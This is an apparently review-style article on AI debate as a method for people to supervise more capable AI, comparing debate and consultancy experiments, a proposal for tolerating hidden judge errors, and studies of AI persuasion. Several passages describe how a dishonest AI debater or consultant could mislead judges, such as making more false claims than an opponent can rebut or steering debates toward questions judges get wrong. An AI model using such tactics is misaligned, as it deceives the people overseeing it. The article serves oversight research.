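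### Setting up a debate

These early trials and the later experiments suggest a basic procedure:

1. Choose questions with a known answer and a plausible wrong one. The debaters need to know more than the judge, and the judge needs something to check. Irving and Askell point out that a debate about a coin toss only the debaters saw would be useless.
2. Assign the true and false answers to the debaters at random. Also randomise which answer the judge reads first.
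3. Ask the judge for an answer and a probability before the debate.
4. Have both debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then exchange replies for a fixed number of rounds. Give both the same word limit.
5. Let the judge ask questions between rounds.
6. Ask for a final answer, a probability and a short reason.
7. Reveal the correct answer in practice debates, and hold it back in the ones that count until the judge has finished.

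Judges usually get checkable facts from verified quotations. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments at New York University, describes debaters who could show the judge verified quotations from a story the judge hadn't read. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the text, but not that they mean what the debater says, so the opponent must have a chance to quote the sentences around them.

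A short word limit saves the judge's time but makes ambiguity harder to remove, as the physics debates showed. Researchers should therefore test the limit in a pilot with experienced debaters on both sides. AISI also suggests checking whether small changes to a debate lead to very different outcomes. For example, a team could reword the question slightly and see whether judges still choose the same answer.

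The judge's probabilities need a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% scores 0.04, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debaters can earn the probability that the judge gives to their answer, which makes one debater's gain the other's loss. The judge's pay should depend on accuracy alone, because a judge who shares in a debater's winnings has a reason to favour that debater.

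It's better to ask judges for the probability that a named answer is true than for their general confidence. In a 2025 experiment described below, judges rated their confidence in their answers to true-or-false claims from 0 to 100, and some gave ratings under 40. If such a rating is a probability, the judge thought the other answer was more likely, but the judge may only have meant "not very sure".

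Both debaters and judges need practice. Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, the amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even one to two years later. Experiments are needed to find out whether training works as well for judging debates, and researchers should test trained judges on new subjects to see whether the skill carries over.

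Researchers also have to decide which judges to keep. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes 30 judges recruited through Pareto, a referral-based platform. Khan and colleagues filtered them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. This restriction is sensible because researchers can't select judges by accuracy on questions whose answers are unknown. But the filter may remove a judge who was right when the others were wrong.

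### Four experiments compared

Parrish and colleagues began with very short debates in 2022. People read hard questions about long texts and wrote arguments for both a right and a wrong answer to each question, first in a single round and then with a round of counterarguments. Neither version made judges more accurate.

The next year, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear benefit from debate. Competitive debaters, including half of the university's debate team, argued with access to the passage. The judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters on a similar task.

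| Experiment | Debaters | What judges had | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | One or two rounds of written arguments | No improvement | – |
| Michael and colleagues | Competitive debaters | Arguments and short quotations from a hidden text | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | A transcript about a hidden text | 88% | 78% |
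| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Three rounds with cited sources, and their own questions | 70.1% | 60.0% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They screened 650 people on Prolific and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the answers for the 121 claims against scientific papers. The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

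The judges answered before and after three rounds, which took about 11 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, while it changed from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Their stated confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335. Assuming the usual form of the score, the judges would have scored better after consultancy by always saying 50%.

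Debate's lead was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges. The lead among sceptical judges could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the groups (p = 0.13). Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptical judges 62.0%, so general opinions about the pandemic evidently gave little guidance on such specific claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome prejudice than the choice of subject suggests.

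### What might explain the split

Debate led consultancy by about ten points in all three later experiments. The tasks and judges differed so much that the similar size of the leads is probably a coincidence, but debate did better each time. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, which used claims about little-known technology, the lead was almost nine points. There are several possible explanations for Parrish and colleagues' null result.

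Judges in the experiments by Michael and Rahman and their colleagues could question the debaters. With a single round of arguments, an honest debater can't answer a lie, and with two rounds they can reply only once. The informal computer science debate shows how much one uncorrected misunderstanding can matter. But Khan and colleagues tried debates with and without questions from the judge, and judges who only read a transcript still did well, so live questions can't be essential if the debaters reply to each other fully enough.

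Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with AI debaters, who were less skilled. They found that the more skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where a skilled liar has no opponent to expose the lie. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. If this pattern holds, experiments with weak debaters underestimate how much debate helps judges.

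Khan and colleagues filtered their judges for agreement and good explanations. Barnes and colleagues had worried about judges who hurried, and a hurried judge may pick the better-written argument. But Barnes and colleagues' motivated judges also failed, so effort isn't enough.

A quotation can settle what happened in a story, but it usually can't settle whether a medical claim is true, because the judge also has to know how good the cited study is and whether others disagree with it. This may be why debate added 28 points to unaided accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment and only seven in Rahman and colleagues'. The problem was worse in the physics debates because judges had to follow unfamiliar concepts.

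The experiments by Michael and Khan and their colleagues tested some of these factors separately, but they don't show which one made Parrish and colleagues' debates fail, so the explanations remain guesses. A useful next step would be to repeat those short debates with the same questions and debaters, changing only the number of rounds or only whether the judge may ask questions.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

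One advantage of consultancy as a comparison condition is that judges score about 50% whether they guess or blindly trust the consultant. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a model learns to win a person's approval without an opponent to contradict it.

But a consultant that is wrong half the time is far less reliable than most models people would use. The judges' results in Rahman and colleagues' experiment show how much this matters. By their figures, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If the consultant is right a share p of the time, and judges respond in the same way, then

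accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

Judges' accuracy with a consultant matches debate's 70% when p, the probability that the consultant is right, is about 0.7. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time. They would probably also learn to trust such a consultant more, which would raise their average accuracy further but make them worse at catching its mistakes.

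So an average over equal numbers of true and false consultancies shows how well judges cope with a persuasive adviser who may be wrong, but not whether debate would improve on an ordinary assistant. The 37% is the more informative half of the result. Judges who started with the correct answer gave it up in about half the sessions where the consultant argued against it.

Another objection is that debate could beat consultancy because judges hear more relevant facts, even if the debaters' replies to each other add nothing. The judge hears the case for the correct answer in every debate but in only half of consultancies. To test this, researchers could add one condition in which judges read both opening arguments and no replies, and another in which they see the same quotations without any argument. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, reports for both verdicts didn't help, which suggests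 that hearing both sides isn't always enough.

How hard consultancy is for judges also depends on how persuasive the consultant is, and in the NYU code-debate pilots, the consultants couldn't defend false answers. It makes sense to keep consultancy as one of several comparisons, alongside judges with no help and judges who hear an adviser that chooses the answer it thinks is correct.

Beating a comparison condition may also be too low a standard. Barnes and colleagues originally planned to compare judges who had seen a debate with judges who had seen one explanation, for either the right or the wrong answer. They replaced this with a target of more than 90% accuracy after at most ten minutes of reading and judging. They reasoned that training needs honesty to have a systematic advantage, and a small average lead doesn't show that. No debate result in the table reaches 90%, although Khan and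 colleagues' 88% comes close. People who could read the text had scored 89% on the hard questions in that dataset. Khan and colleagues expected expert accuracy to be higher on their own questions, because they kept only those that people without a time limit had always answered correctly.

### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

A human judge may be consistently wrong about certain questions, even after a good debate. In 2025, UK AISI proposed a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors. The method assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

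One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may change the human judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions, in any way he likes. If human errors fall within that fraction, Bob can correct all of them, so Alice can't win by relying on a human mistake. But he can also change correct answers, so she needs an argument that would hold whichever answers he changed.

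Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe. If her case depends on one human judgment that an inspection was thorough, Bob overrules that judgment and she loses. If she can also point to a load test and a set of sensor readings, each sufficient alone, Bob has to use more of his allowance. The proposal therefore favours arguments with several independent supports and rejects some true claims that have only one.

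Bob must use a rule fixed in advance to decide which answers to overrule. Otherwise, he could choose them to suit each turn of the debate. The rule would be far too long to write down, so the proposal borrows the idea behind cross-examination and has a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, decide whether to overrule each answer. Cliff restarts from the same state every time. Researchers can ask him about a sample of questions to check that he stays within the limit.

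The limit also depends on which questions researchers count. If people are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions, they can be misled on 10,000 of them. Debaters who have learned to win might steer every debate to one of those. The error rate on the questions judges face would then be 100%, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. The post acknowledges this difficulty but doesn't resolve it.

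A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. This is the central weakness, because researchers can't count judges' mistakes without an answer key. Even with one, they would need judges to answer about 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that judges err on fewer than 1% of questions.

The reply to the comment offers two partial solutions. Where more time, people and expertise give better answers, researchers can compare ordinary judgments with more careful ones. That would catch slips and gaps in knowledge, but not errors the careful group shares. The other option is to raise ε until debate stops making useful progress on a task, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, but the true rate could be higher, and the reply acknowledges that the option "isn't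 amazing".

The same commenter also noted that any single debate depends on a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that matters and still stay within his limit. A true claim could then lose unless Alice can prove it without relying on human answers. Counting only the questions that arise in debates would make this harder for Bob, but the trained debaters influence which questions arise.

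### Persuasion with and without an opponent

By 2026, AI systems had become more persuasive than the people who might play their role in a debate experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or AI persuader, and rated their agreement again.

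The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and an AI raised their donations more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

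Coaching didn't reliably help the debaters. 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions using a tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

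Participants hardly noticed when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The effects on opinions faded a good deal over the next five to ten months, but a debate judge gives a verdict before that fading can happen.

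These conversations resemble consultancy, because each person heard one persuader and nobody contradicted it. They are strong evidence against relying on a person's impression of a single persuasive AI, but they don't show that an AI arguing for a falsehood would beat an equally capable AI arguing for the truth. If both debaters are equally fast and fluent, neither has much of the advantage that an AI has over people, and the outcome depends on whether truth is easier to defend. Most of the experiments measured opinions on policies, which can't be marked right or wrong, so they can't show how often a judge would choose the wrong answer to a factual question.

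An experiment with an opponent gave a much more even result. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts in the Oxford style, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the experts on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but not on most substantive ones, including evidence. The opponent's replies may have cancelled some of the model's advantage, though the two studies also differed in their models, formats and measures. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether a person or the model had argued it.

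For debate experiments, the number of claims is the more worrying part of Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Rebutting a one-sentence false claim may take four sentences. With equal word limits, a dishonest debater could make more false claims than the honest one has room to answer, and the judge might count the unanswered ones as true. The format Barnes and colleagues developed would reduce this risk by limiting each round to a single claim. Researchers could test it by having the same pairs of AI debaters argue both in free text and with one disputed claim per round, then comparing how often judges choose the false answer.
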